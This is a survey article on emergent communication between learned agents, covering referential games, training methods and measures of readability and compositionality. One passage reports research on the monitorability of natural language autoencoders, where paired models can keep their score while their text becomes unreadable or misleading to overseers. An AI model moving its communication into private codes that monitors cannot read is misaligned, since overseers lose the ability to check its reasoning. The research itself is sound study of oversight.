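# Task-optimal versus human-readable protocols in learned multi-agent communication

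## Learned protocols and the standards they are judged by

Learned multi-agent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research in which several programs, called agents, develop their own way of passing information to one another as they learn a shared task. The designer supplies the task, a score and a means of sending signals, but does not specify what the signals will mean. Research using neural networks for this grew rapidly between 2016 and 2018, and *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications on the subject. The agents often do the task well in a code that people cannot read. Designers can steer training towards codes that people can read, and so check or use themselves, but these may need longer messages or more training. Researchers disagree about how large these drawbacks are and when they are worth accepting.

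In this literature, an agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Agents are trained to increase a number called the reward. In most studies they all receive the same reward, so none gains by misleading another. A message channel passes one agent's output to another as input, and each message is usually small, such as a single bit or one symbol from a fixed list. The protocol is the shared rule agents use to turn their information into messages and messages into actions. Researchers call it emergent communication when a protocol develops through training or repeated interaction, without a designer specifying it.

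### How agents learn a protocol

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) set out two methods that later work has built on. One of their test tasks was an old riddle in which a warden each day brings one prisoner, chosen at random, into a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may also declare that every prisoner has now been in the room. All the prisoners go free if the declaration is true and die if it is false. They can communicate only through the switch, which carries one bit.

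Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) is a trial-and-error method that treats a message as one more action. Each agent estimates how much reward will follow each message it could send, usually sends the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. A useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly, and by then the sender may have learned to stop sending it. Chance discovery is also slow because there are so many policies to search. With four prisoners, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies.

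The alternative, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), joins the agents' networks during training. A message is then a real number, and the receiver's error flows back through the channel to the sender, indicating which way to change the number. After training, the system separates the agents and reduces each message to one bit, which is 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise. Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel during training, which pushed the messages towards two extremes, so reducing them to bits lost little information.

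With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each had their own network did no better than agents with no channel, while DIAL agents that shared one network did best. When agents had to tell each other, one bit at a time, which handwritten digit they saw, DIAL produced a binary code for the digits and RIAL failed to learn. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a continuous channel in effect turns the agents into a single large network.

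Researchers still use trial and error because it needs no access to another agent's internals. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of agents that take turns as speaker and listener. The speaker's update minimises −R log π(w), where π(w) is the probability the speaker gave to the word w it sent, and R is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. A success therefore makes the word more probable in similar scenes, while a failure leaves the speaker unchanged. The listener learns from both successes and failures, because the game reveals the right answer after a failure. It also learns to copy the speaker's choice of word.

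None of these training rules includes a term for how well an outside observer could understand the messages. To interpret the three-prisoner protocol, Foerster and colleagues had to sample 1,000 episodes and extract a decision tree from them.

### The referential game

Most of the field's experiments use some version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In a referential game, a speaker sees a target and a listener must identify it from the speaker's message. Take a world of eight objects, each large or small, red or blue, round or square. A round goes like this:

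1. The game draws a target, say the small blue round object, and shows it to the speaker.
2. The speaker sends a message.
3. The listener receives the message, looks at all eight objects in shuffled order, and picks one.
4. If the pick is the target, both agents receive a reward of 1. Otherwise both receive 0.
5. The training procedure adjusts both networks, and the next round begins.

At the start the messages mean nothing, and the listener picks the right object one time in eight. Suppose that, by chance, the speaker sends the letter E for the small blue round object and the listener picks it. Both become a little more likely to do the same again, and over thousands of rounds these chance successes develop into a protocol.

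Small changes to the rules alter how many messages the agents need. Suppose the listener chooses between only two of the eight objects. A speaker that sees only the target still needs eight different messages, because any two objects might appear together, but a speaker that sees both candidates needs only two. The agents can agree on a private ranking of the eight objects, and the speaker can then signal whether the target is the higher or lower of the two, which works for all 28 possible pairs.

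Real networks have done something very similar. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had agents play a game with pairs of photographs drawn from 463 categories, with up to 100 symbols available. One type of speaker used 58 symbols, and the agents succeeded every time. With another type, which used only two symbols, they succeeded 99 percent of the time.

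### Four standards

Three protocols that all play the eight-object game perfectly are enough to distinguish the standards people use to judge protocols.

| Object | One letter per object | One letter per attribute | Mixed attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| large red round | F | mta | mta |
| large red square | C | mto | mko |
| large blue round | H | mka | pka |
| large blue square | A | mko | pto |
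| small red round | G | pta | pta |
| small red square | B | pto | pko |
| small blue round | E | pka | mka |
| small blue square | D | pko | mto |

In the attribute code, m and p stand for large and small, t and k for red and blue, and a and o for round and square. The mixed code uses the same eight strings, but only its last letter matches an ordinary word. Its first letter m covers things that are either large and red or small and blue, and its second letter t covers red round things and blue square ones.

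Task reward is the success rate, and the three codes tie on it. The referential game is a clean test because the listener has no legitimate way to improve its score except by using the message. Richer tasks give a less clear test. For example, Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, whatever their messages contained.

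Message cost is what the messages use up: symbols, bits, time, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Designers can build it into the training by charging for it, so that the agents maximise

J = E[R] − λ E[c(m)],

where R is the task reward, c(m) the cost of message m, and λ the price per unit. A task-optimal protocol is one that no other protocol beats on J. With λ at zero, all three codes are task-optimal. Put a price on each letter and the one-letter code beats the other two. Put the price on bits instead and the tie returns, at least when the eight objects are equally common, because one choice among eight carries exactly as much as three choices between two (log₂ 8 = 3 bits). Any statement that a readable code "costs more" therefore depends on what the charge is for.

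A protocol is human-readable if a person can understand its messages correctly, either unaided or after brief learning. An opaque protocol works for the agents, but people cannot understand its messages. The direct test of readability is to put a person in the listener's place. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in 2016, after training in which the speaker also learned the ordinary names of some images. They showed online participants two pictures and the English word attached to the speaker's symbol. The participants picked the right picture 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

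Generality is how well a protocol works with new tasks, new objects and new partners. If training leaves out the small blue square, the one-letter code has no message for it, but the attribute code already supplies *pko*. The mixed code also supplies a message, *mto*, provided both agents learned its rule rather than memorising seven strings. A protocol can be general and still opaque. Handling new objects doesn't make a code work with new partners, and none of the three codes means anything to an agent that hasn't learned it. Lazaridou and Baroni complained that most experiments up to 2020 tested agents only with the partners they had trained with, which makes it hard to tell a general skill from habits those partners share. In addition to success, Toquebiau and colleagues measure the probability that two agents use the same word for the same scene, and they found that languages scoring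 higher on this measure are easier to learn.

### Three sources of opacity

Peters and colleagues warn that training on reward alone can produce "simple gibberish" that helps with the task. Such gibberish arises in different ways, and what helps a reader understand one kind does little for another.

Sometimes the ideas are familiar and only the labels are arbitrary, as in the attribute code. Lewis's general account of convention, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), makes arbitrariness part of the definition, so a regularity counts as a convention only if another would have served the group just as well. There are 40,320 ways (8 × 7 × … × 1) to assign eight letters to eight objects, and every one earns the same reward.

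Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a version of this for a current oversight tool. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One writes an English description of another model's internal state, and the other rebuilds the state from it. If the writer replaces its texts with others using any one-to-one mapping, and the rebuilder reverses the mapping before reading, the pair's reconstruction score stays exactly the same, but what an outsider understands from the text can change completely. The proof doesn't rule out that the score tracks readability in the pairs that training actually produces, but Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which it didn't. A pair that started out writing implausible descriptions ended with nearly the same score as the standard pair (0.68 against 0.70), while about a tenth as many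 of its claims were plausible.

For labels that are merely arbitrary, the remedy is a dictionary. Six entries cover the attribute code.

Dictionaries work much less well when the agents' categories match no human concept. A reader can memorise all eight strings of the mixed code, but this becomes impractical as the world grows. With 20 two-valued attributes, a code with one label per value needs 40 entries, while a list of whole messages needs 1,048,576. The photograph game is a real example of categories that match no human concept. In a 2018 experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni recount, Bouchacourt and Baroni tested agents trained on the photographs with patches of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well as before. Their symbols can't have stood for dogs and cars, and probably reflected some comparison of shallow visual features. Here the reader has to learn new concepts, or the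 designer has to change the training so that the agents' categories move closer to human ones. Lazaridou and colleagues tried changing the training by showing speaker and listener different pictures of the same kind of thing (a Chihuahua for one, a Boston terrier for the other), so that matching low-level detail no longer helped. With 100 symbols available, the share of objects whose symbol fitted a human category rose only from 41 to 45 percent for one type of speaker.

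Extreme abbreviation causes a different problem. If every candidate object is large and round, "red" can be a complete message, but someone who sees only that message cannot tell which object it means, even though it is plain English. The prisoners' switch is the extreme case. From the third day on, a prisoner who enters the room needs to know whether one or two others have been there before, and can work this out from the switch position only by knowing the day and the agreed rule. A dictionary doesn't help when the same signal means different things at different times. Either the reader needs the context that the agents share, or the agents must send longer, less efficient messages.

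The sources often occur together. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), models that handle both images and text played the referential game with ten pictures at a time. When limited to one word per picture, GPT-4o (2024) invented the word in 64 percent of cases for computer-drawn scenes and 14 percent for photographs. Some of the invented words, like "Surfdog", are abbreviations that a person can guess, while others, like "blorple", are arbitrary labels. When told to devise a concise code, the model reached 89 percent accuracy on pictures of flags with ten-character messages, compared with 79 percent in ordinary English. A listener that took the code for ordinary English scored lower than one told it was a code, by 10 to 15 percentage points on the flags and 30 to 40 on the drawn scenes.

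Those language-model agents start with human language, while nearly all the others described so far started with none. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) defines the field to exclude systems that simply learned from human text. The language-model agents' labels are readable at first, but reward or a limit on length may move them away from human language. Denamganaï looked for private conventions in two natural language autoencoders, both of which had begun by imitating English explanations, and found them in one.

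Several kinds of evidence bear on the size of the trade-off. A proof can establish what the best protocol looks like for tasks that meet its assumptions. Simulations with small networks show which protocols training finds in environments simple enough for the experimenter to control. Only tests with people measure readability directly; tests that use a language model as the listener measure it indirectly. Experiments with language models use agents closer to those that companies deploy. Reports from working systems can give costs under real workloads, but they often don't compare them with the costs of a different protocol.

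## What theory says about the best protocol for a task

David Lewis designed his signalling games to explain how signals could acquire meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a church sexton during the American Revolution knows whether the British soldiers are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere doesn't know, but he can see the belfry, where the sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns. Revere then either goes home or warns people of an attack by land or by sea. Both men want Revere's action to fit what the British are doing, and any matching of lantern counts to the three possibilities will do as long as they both use it.

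In the general form of a signaling game, a sender observes one of several states and picks a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain when the receiver picks it. These games are simple enough that one can count the best protocols exactly.

### Codes that tie

The lantern game has six perfect codes (3 × 2 × 1), and the eight-object game has 40,320, as counted before. The eight-object game has the same number if the signals are strings of three binary symbols, from 000 to 111, instead of single letters. In 48 of these codes, or one in 840, each position stands for one attribute. The 48 comes from multiplying the 3! = 6 ways to assign size, colour and shape to the three positions by the 2³ = 8 ways to choose which value each 1 stands for.

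Another 1,296 codes work like the mixed code described earlier, in which every position follows a rule but at least one rule compares attributes (a 1 might mean "large and red, or small and blue"). In the remaining 38,976 codes, at least one position doesn't follow even a rule of that kind. All the codes earn the same reward, so a structured code is among the best, but reward doesn't favor it over the others.

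Something other than the reward has to decide between equally good protocols. Lewis thought that people begin with a convention by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out, and that precedent then strengthens it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied models in which successful strategies spread through a population, and concluded that the choice of signalling system is "a matter of chance, not of salience". A code with one position per attribute might well stand out to a person, but nothing in the reward favours it when neural networks are trained.

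### What changes when messages cost something

If the agents are penalized for every bit they send and both see the same two candidates, the private ranking from the eight-object game lets them use a single bit, meaning "earlier" or "later" in their shared order. If the objects are numbered 1 to 8 in that order, object 4 is "earlier" beside objects 5 to 8 and "later" beside objects 1 to 3. Every object except the first and the last gets both messages, depending on the other candidate, so the message can't stand for a property of the object.

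A listener who hears "earlier" without seeing the candidates learns little. The target is object *k* with probability (8 − *k*)/28, so the best guess is object 1, which is right a quarter of the time. No other one-bit code does better for this listener, because two messages allow only two different guesses and each object is the target one time in eight.

Compare this with codes that describe the target by properties fixed in advance:

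| Protocol | Bits | Success with the two candidates in view | Success with no candidates in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size only | 1 | 79% | 25% |
| Size and colour | 2 | 93% | 50% |
| Size, colour and shape | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier or later in the order | 1 | 100% | 25% |

The one-bit order code uses a third as many bits as the full description and is equally accurate, but only if the listener can see the candidates.

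The agents don't need an order, because they can settle each of the 28 pairs separately. This gives 2²⁸ possible codes, about 268 million, and all of them are perfect. Only 40,320 of these codes follow a single order, and 48 of those order the objects by attribute, for example large before small, then red before blue, then round before square. A person who could see the candidates could probably learn such a rule quickly. For most of the other codes, they would need something close to a table of all 28 pairs.

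With three candidates in view, a one-bit code can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. For any given trio, its two messages can lead the listener to at most two of the objects, and the third is the target a third of the time.

If each bit reduces the reward by λ, the full description yields 1 − 3λ and the order code yields 1 − λ, so readability lowers the reward by 2λ. This gap is zero if messages carry no penalty and two percentage points if λ is 0.01. When λ exceeds 1/14 of the reward, the best readable code drops one property, and above 1/7 it drops another. The gap reaches its maximum at λ = 1/7, where it is 3/14 of the reward, or about 21 points.

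The best protocol also depends on whether the penalty on messages is per word or per bit. A speaker who sees both candidates can name whichever property separates them, as people do when they say "the red one". With a per-word penalty, that single word is penalized no more than "earlier". With a per-bit penalty, a choice among six words takes three bits when all the words have the same length, so the order code is again the better choice.

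A human-readable protocol can earn as much reward as any other in many tasks besides this game, provided that messages carry no penalty, there are enough of them to describe everything the speaker observed, and the listener can use the whole description. Under any other protocol, the speaker works out its message from the same observation, so a listener with the full description can work out that message and act on it in the same way. Readability reduces reward only where the task penalizes length or time, or limits the capacity of the channel or the agents. The argument also assumes that human language can describe the observation, which is easy for eight toy objects and much harder for the fine detail of a photograph.

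### Picking the target or rebuilding it

When there are fewer messages than objects, some objects have to share a message, and the task affects which ones can do so without reducing the reward. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) compares two tasks. The first, discrimination, is the ordinary referential game. In the second, reconstruction, the listener sees no candidates and has to produce a copy of the target, and the penalty is the squared distance between the copy and the target. In both tasks the speaker sees only the target, so it can't use a code like "earlier or later".

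They call a protocol semantically consistent if two objects that share a message are, on average, more alike than two objects drawn at random. With each object X written as a list of numbers, and "alike" meaning close together, the condition becomes

E[Var(X | message)] < Var(X).

They proved that every optimal protocol for reconstruction meets this condition, and that an optimal protocol for discrimination may fail it.

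Their counterexample uses twelve numbers, 1 to 6 and −1 to −6, and six messages. The speaker sends one message for 3 and −3, another for 4 and −4, and so on. The listener sees the target and one distractor, drawn independently. The target and distractor share a message one time in six, and the listener then has to guess, so it succeeds 11 times in 12 overall. If neighbours share a message instead (1 with 2, 3 with 4), the success rate is again 11 in 12.

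With one distractor, the best achievable loss is proportional to Σ P(m)², where P(m) is how often the speaker sends message m. This sum depends only on how often each message is sent, not on what the message covers, and it is lowest when all messages are equally common. So all 10,395 ways to sort the twelve numbers into six pairs are optimal for discrimination.

In reconstruction, the listener's best answer is the average of the numbers that share the message, and the expected penalty is the variance within that group. If each number shares a message with its negative, as 3 does with −3, the average is always 0 and the penalty is about 15.2, the same as with no message at all. If neighbours share a message, the penalty is 0.25, and no other way of pairing the numbers does as well. Ben Zion and colleagues point out that this within-group variance is the quantity that k-means clustering, a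 standard method of sorting data into compact groups, is designed to minimise.

The proofs assume that the listener can compute any function of what it receives. The reconstruction result also assumes that the speaker can produce at least one semantically consistent protocol, and the discrimination result assumes that distractors are drawn independently of the target. Ben Zion and colleagues analysed other ways to choose distractors. If the distractors always come from a different category than the target, the best protocols tend to use each message for only one category. If they always come from the target's own category, the incentive reverses, and the messages carry little information about categories.

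Semantic consistency is a weaker guide to readability than its name suggests. The code in the counterexample fails the test, yet a person could learn it at once because each message gives the distance from zero. Any code with a separate message for every object passes, including all 40,320 such codes for the eight objects, whether or not a person could read them. The result still shows that success at discrimination is not evidence of sensible categories. Reconstruction favours categories that people would recognise only to the extent that distance between the agents' inputs matches what people find similar, and Ben Zion and colleagues list their reliance on distance as a limitation.

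### The Information Bottleneck

Human languages also put many different things under one word. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, asked whether they do so efficiently, and measured efficiency with the Information Bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant. In their model the speaker has a meaning M in mind and says a word W, and U is the actual colour. A meaning is a spread of probability over colours rather than one exact shade, because perception is imprecise. The best naming system minimises

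F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U).

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term, complexity, measures how finely the words divide up the speaker's meanings. The second, informativeness, measures how much a listener learns about the colour from the word. The number β sets how many bits of complexity a bit of informativeness is worth. When β is 1 or less, the optimum is a single word for everything. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper on the same model, explains that every colour gets its own word as β grows without limit.

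Unlike the per-bit penalty in the order code, this penalty depends on the distinctions a code makes and ignores the length of its words. Swapping the words around leaves both terms of the bottleneck unchanged, so the bottleneck can at most predict which categories a code will have, not which words will label them.

The evidence comes from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, with English added from another study. All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with β only slightly above 1 (about 1.03). Zaslavsky and colleagues also made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its categories around the colour wheel. Of the real languages, 93 percent were more efficient than all their variants, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs.

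The match between the predicted and actual colour categories is less secure. The model requires an estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour. The researchers derived theirs from the naming data, though they tested it on languages left out of the estimate. The average difference between a language and its theoretical optimum was 0.18 with this estimate and 0.39 when they treated all colours as equally common, on a scale where 0 means identical systems. The model also predicts that yellow is the first category to emerge, whereas the simplest real systems centre on black, white and red.

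A code can also be efficient without being human-like. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier generated 800 artificial colour-naming systems by placing category centres at random. All were highly efficient, but 38 percent were quite unlike any language in the survey, and as a group these were more efficient than the human languages. This helps explain why the neural networks in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) could be efficient and still draw some categories differently from people.

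### Codes that newcomers can learn

Real languages have to pass from one generation to the next, a pressure that the bottleneck formula leaves out. The theory of iterated learning, which Carlsson and colleagues trace to the linguist Simon Kirby (2001) and others, describes a chain of learners in which each learns from the previous one's examples, then produces examples for the next. No learner sees every case, so learners pass a code on intact only if they can work out the parts they haven't seen.

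Counting the examples a learner needs shows why this favours structure. With the same eight objects and three-symbol strings, a learner of an arbitrary code has to see seven objects with their strings before the eighth is certain. A learner who assumes one position per attribute needs only three well-chosen examples. The first gives a starting point, the second differs from it only in size and so shows which position stands for size, and the third does the same for colour. With 20 two-valued attributes, the arbitrary code takes 1,048,575 examples and the attribute code as few as six, so a chain of learners would introduce errors into the arbitrary code each time it was passed on.

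But codes whose positions compare attributes also survive. A learner that expects rules of that kind can recover one from four examples in the small world and 21 in the large one. Requiring a code to be learnable therefore rules out arbitrary lists but does much less to separate readable rules from opaque ones. Which of those is favored depends on the rules the learners learn most easily, and these may differ between neural networks and people.

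Carlsson and colleagues tested the theory with small neural networks that named colours. In each generation, a new speaker learned from 300 colour-name pairs produced by the previous speaker, too few to cover all 330 colour chips. A new listener then learned from the speaker. The two then played a naming game for a shared reward, which was higher the closer the listener's chosen colour was to the target. Afterwards, the speaker produced the examples for the next generation. The process ran for up to 250 generations.

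Learning and communication together produced efficient systems that resembled human ones more closely than the random systems did. All the resulting systems fell within the range of complexity found in human languages, even when the agents had 100 words available. Learning alone made the systems too simple, with about 6 percent using one word for all colours, while communication alone made them too complex. When the researchers started from the efficient but unfamiliar systems, the average difference from the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency rose slightly. Most of the three-word systems also resembled human languages with three colour words, whereas the bottleneck optimum does not.

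These results suggest that human-like categories need not be less efficient, at least for colour. They don't show that generational turnover would produce readable codes in general. The agents received colours as coordinates in a space built on human perception, and the reward measured closeness in that same space, so human similarity was already part of the task. The University of Gothenburg's headline for the study, *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans*, claims much more than these results show. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a continuing debate over whether learners push only towards simplicity, so that the pressure to be informative must come from language users.

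### Whether training reaches the optimum

Agents may not learn a protocol even when it is proven to be the best, and this is true even in Lewis's own games. Under the simplest learning rule, a player becomes more likely to repeat a choice the more it has succeeded. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this rule almost certainly leads to a perfect code. With more states, it can fail. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021), about 9 percent of simulated runs fail to reach an optimal code with three states, 21 percent with four and 59 percent with eight.

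The failures are stable arrangements that neither player can improve alone. Suppose the sender uses signal A for both state 1 and state 2, and uses B and C interchangeably for state 3. The receiver answers A by choosing act 1 or act 2 at random, and answers B or C with act 3. If the states are equally likely, the players succeed two times in three. If the sender tries B for state 2, the receiver responds with act 3 and both lose. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, found that the more the states differ in probability, the more likely evolving populations are to end up with uninformative signals.

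A different learning rule can remove the problem. Shearer proved in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that one such rule always reaches an optimal code when there are as many signals as states, no matter how probable each state is. The proof does not determine which of the equally good codes the agents will reach.

Training can also favour some codes over others that earn the same reward. Ben Zion and colleagues trained networks on pictures of coloured shapes. In theory, the discrimination agents could have grouped the pictures arbitrarily without performing worse, but pictures that shared a message varied 18 percent less than in a random grouping with the same group sizes. For the reconstruction agents, they varied 48 percent less. The discrimination agents picked the target from 41 candidates 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent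 for the reconstruction agents. On handwritten digits, the reconstruction agents did better, with 88 percent success against 79 percent.

In theory, discrimination rewards agents for spreading their messages as evenly as possible. But on the digits, the discrimination agents used about 400 different messages, while the reconstruction agents used about 2,500. Ben Zion and colleagues attribute this mismatch with the theory to the limits of real networks and training methods, which their proofs do not cover.

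## Experiments with agents that start without any language

In the eight-object game, only one perfect code in 840 gives each attribute its own position, so if training settled on a perfect code at random, the code would almost never be readable. Yet by 2017 several papers had reported that human-interpretable language emerged from task reward alone. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed how much such results depend on the limits researchers place on the agents.

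Their game has a questioner and an answerer. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, which differ in colour, shape and style, with four possible values for each. The questioner can't see the object, but knows which two attributes it has to report. Each agent sends one symbol, then each sends another, and the questioner names the two values. The agents trained on 80 percent of the objects, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

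| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, but new objects had no assigned pair.

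The questioner had a vocabulary of three symbols and the answerer had twelve, enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The questioner instead used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it needed, and the answerer used the two symbols it sent jointly to pick one of the 16 possible pairs of values. Two symbols from a list of twelve allow 144 combinations, nine times as many as the agents needed, so neither symbol had to mean anything by itself.

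In the third version, the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell whether a question was the first or the second, so each question had to mean the same thing in both rounds. The questioner used Y to ask for shape and X to ask for colour, and the exchange Y, 1, X, 1 meant a blue triangle. A person could decode this with a short lookup table, but would need to see the questions as well as the answers, because 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X.

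The restrictions did not hurt the agents' performance on familiar objects, and improved it on new ones. But the researchers could choose these restrictions only because they had built the agents' world and knew how many attributes and values it had.

### Photographs and noise

Codes for photographs can also look more meaningful than they are. In 2016, Lazaridou and colleagues found some evidence that their agents' symbols followed human categories. In the best case, 46 percent of objects had a symbol that fitted one of 20 broad categories, such as weapons or mammals, against 19 percent expected by chance. Speakers that used only two symbols seemed to separate living things from non-living ones.

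Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points for each version of the game. In the noise test described earlier, agents trained on identical pictures succeeded 95 percent of the time and agents trained on different pictures of the same kinds of thing succeeded 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Success on noise doesn't quite prove that the symbols had nothing to do with concepts, because a speaker that signalled which of two inputs was more "animal-like" could also rank two patches of noise. The agents' internal representations are better evidence. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar every pair of pictures was in each agent's network, then compared these similarities between the two agents and with those in the original picture features. The two agents agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98),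 but neither agreed much with the features (0.33). Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the features but −0.27 in the speaker's network, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the features but 0.94 in the speaker's network.

When the agents saw different pictures, the distortion was milder, but they learned to communicate in only 19 of the 100 runs, compared with 96 when they saw the same pictures. In both games, a fixed vision network supplied the agents' visual features. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such experiments therefore show how a code relates to its input, but not how agents would learn to see if their vision developed along with the code.

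### Long messages for common meanings

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that an opaque code can also be needlessly long. Their speaker had to identify one of 1,000 inputs, whose frequencies were skewed like those of words in ordinary text, with the most common appearing 13 percent of the time. Human languages tend to use short words for common meanings, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. The speaker had an alphabet of 40 symbols, including an end marker, and could send up to 30 symbols per message, although three would have been enough for any input.

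| Code | Average message length |
| --- | --- |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks with no penalty | 29.40 |

Without a penalty for long messages, the networks identified more than 99 percent of the inputs correctly, but nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common inputs got the longest ones. To find out why, the researchers examined untrained networks. The speakers showed no bias toward long messages, but the listeners responded more distinctly to the long messages of trained speakers than to English words or the shortest code. Long messages were therefore easier for the listeners to tell apart.

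This game did not penalize message length (λ = 0 in the earlier formula), so the long code was task-optimal, and codes a tenth as long were equally good. Once the researchers added a penalty, the most common inputs got the shortest messages, as in human language. But training became slower and failed more often, and with a large enough penalty it always failed. An unreadable code is therefore not evidence that the agents have found an efficient one. They may have settled on whatever code was easiest for the listener's network.

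### Topographic similarity

To compare codes too large to inspect by eye, many researchers adopted topographic similarity, which Brighton and Kirby described in 2006. It measures the extent to which similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, researchers calculate the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages, then correlate the two sets of distances.

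The eight objects from earlier make 28 pairs. The distance between two objects is the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters one would have to change to turn one into the other. The table compares the attribute code (*mta*, *mto* and so on) with the mixed code, whose first two letters compare attributes.

| Attributes that differ | Pairs | Distance between objects | Distance in attribute code | Distance in mixed code |
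| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| size | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| colour | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| shape | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| size and colour | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| size and shape | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| colour and shape | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The correlation is usually Spearman's, which uses ranks. Each list contains twelve 1s, twelve 2s and four 3s. Tied distances share the average of their ranks, so these get ranks of 6.5, 18.5 and 26.5, which differ from the overall average of 14.5 by −8, +4 and +12. For each pair, the difference for the objects is multiplied by the difference for the messages, and the products are added up. The total is 1,536 for the attribute code, the highest possible, and −256 for the mixed code. Dividing by 1,536 gives scores of 1 and −0.17.

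Only the 48 codes with one position per attribute score 1. The one-letter code has no score because its messages are all equally far apart, and a correlation can't be computed when the distances don't vary.

The codes that trained agents develop score much lower than 1. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) gave agents descriptions of 463 kinds of thing, each a list of yes-or-no attributes such as "has a tail". With messages of up to two symbols, the agents picked the right one of five candidates 92 percent of the time, and their code scored 0.13. With up to ten symbols, their accuracy was 98.5 percent and their code scored 0.26.

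Scores in this range are hard to interpret. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) notes that a code that combines symbols in a fixed order can score the same as one that inserts and deletes symbols in no fixed order. The score also depends on how similarity is measured. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) lists two common choices for images: counting the attributes that differ, or comparing the features in the agents' own networks. If those features make a cabin similar to a telephone, a code can score well by following a similarity that no person would recognise.

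### New objects without compositional structure

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from its parts and how they fit together, as in "red triangle". Many researchers wanted compositional codes because they expected agents to need such codes to describe objects the agents had never seen. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in 2020 with objects that had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The listener had to state every attribute, and the test used combinations absent from training.

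Agents in small worlds did badly on new combinations, while agents in large, varied worlds handled them almost perfectly. The researchers therefore warn against concluding much from failures in small worlds, citing the experiment by Kottur and colleagues as an example. Even without limits on memory or vocabulary, more variety might have improved the results on new objects, though it would not necessarily have made the code readable.

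Success on new combinations was almost unrelated to structure. The researchers measured structure with topographic similarity and two stricter measures, and at least one of the three correlated significantly with success in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting they examined closely, codes that were right on more than 98 percent of new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. The mixed code is a small example, since it extends to new objects but has a slightly negative score.

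One of the trained codes was almost readable. It used three symbols to describe two attributes. The third symbol mostly gave the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly gave the second. The first symbol seemed redundant but settled cases that the other two left ambiguous. When the researchers scrambled it, the share of messages for which the listener got both attributes right fell from nearly 100 percent to 61 percent. A person who had worked out only the rules for the second and third symbols would have misread many messages with no sign of the error.

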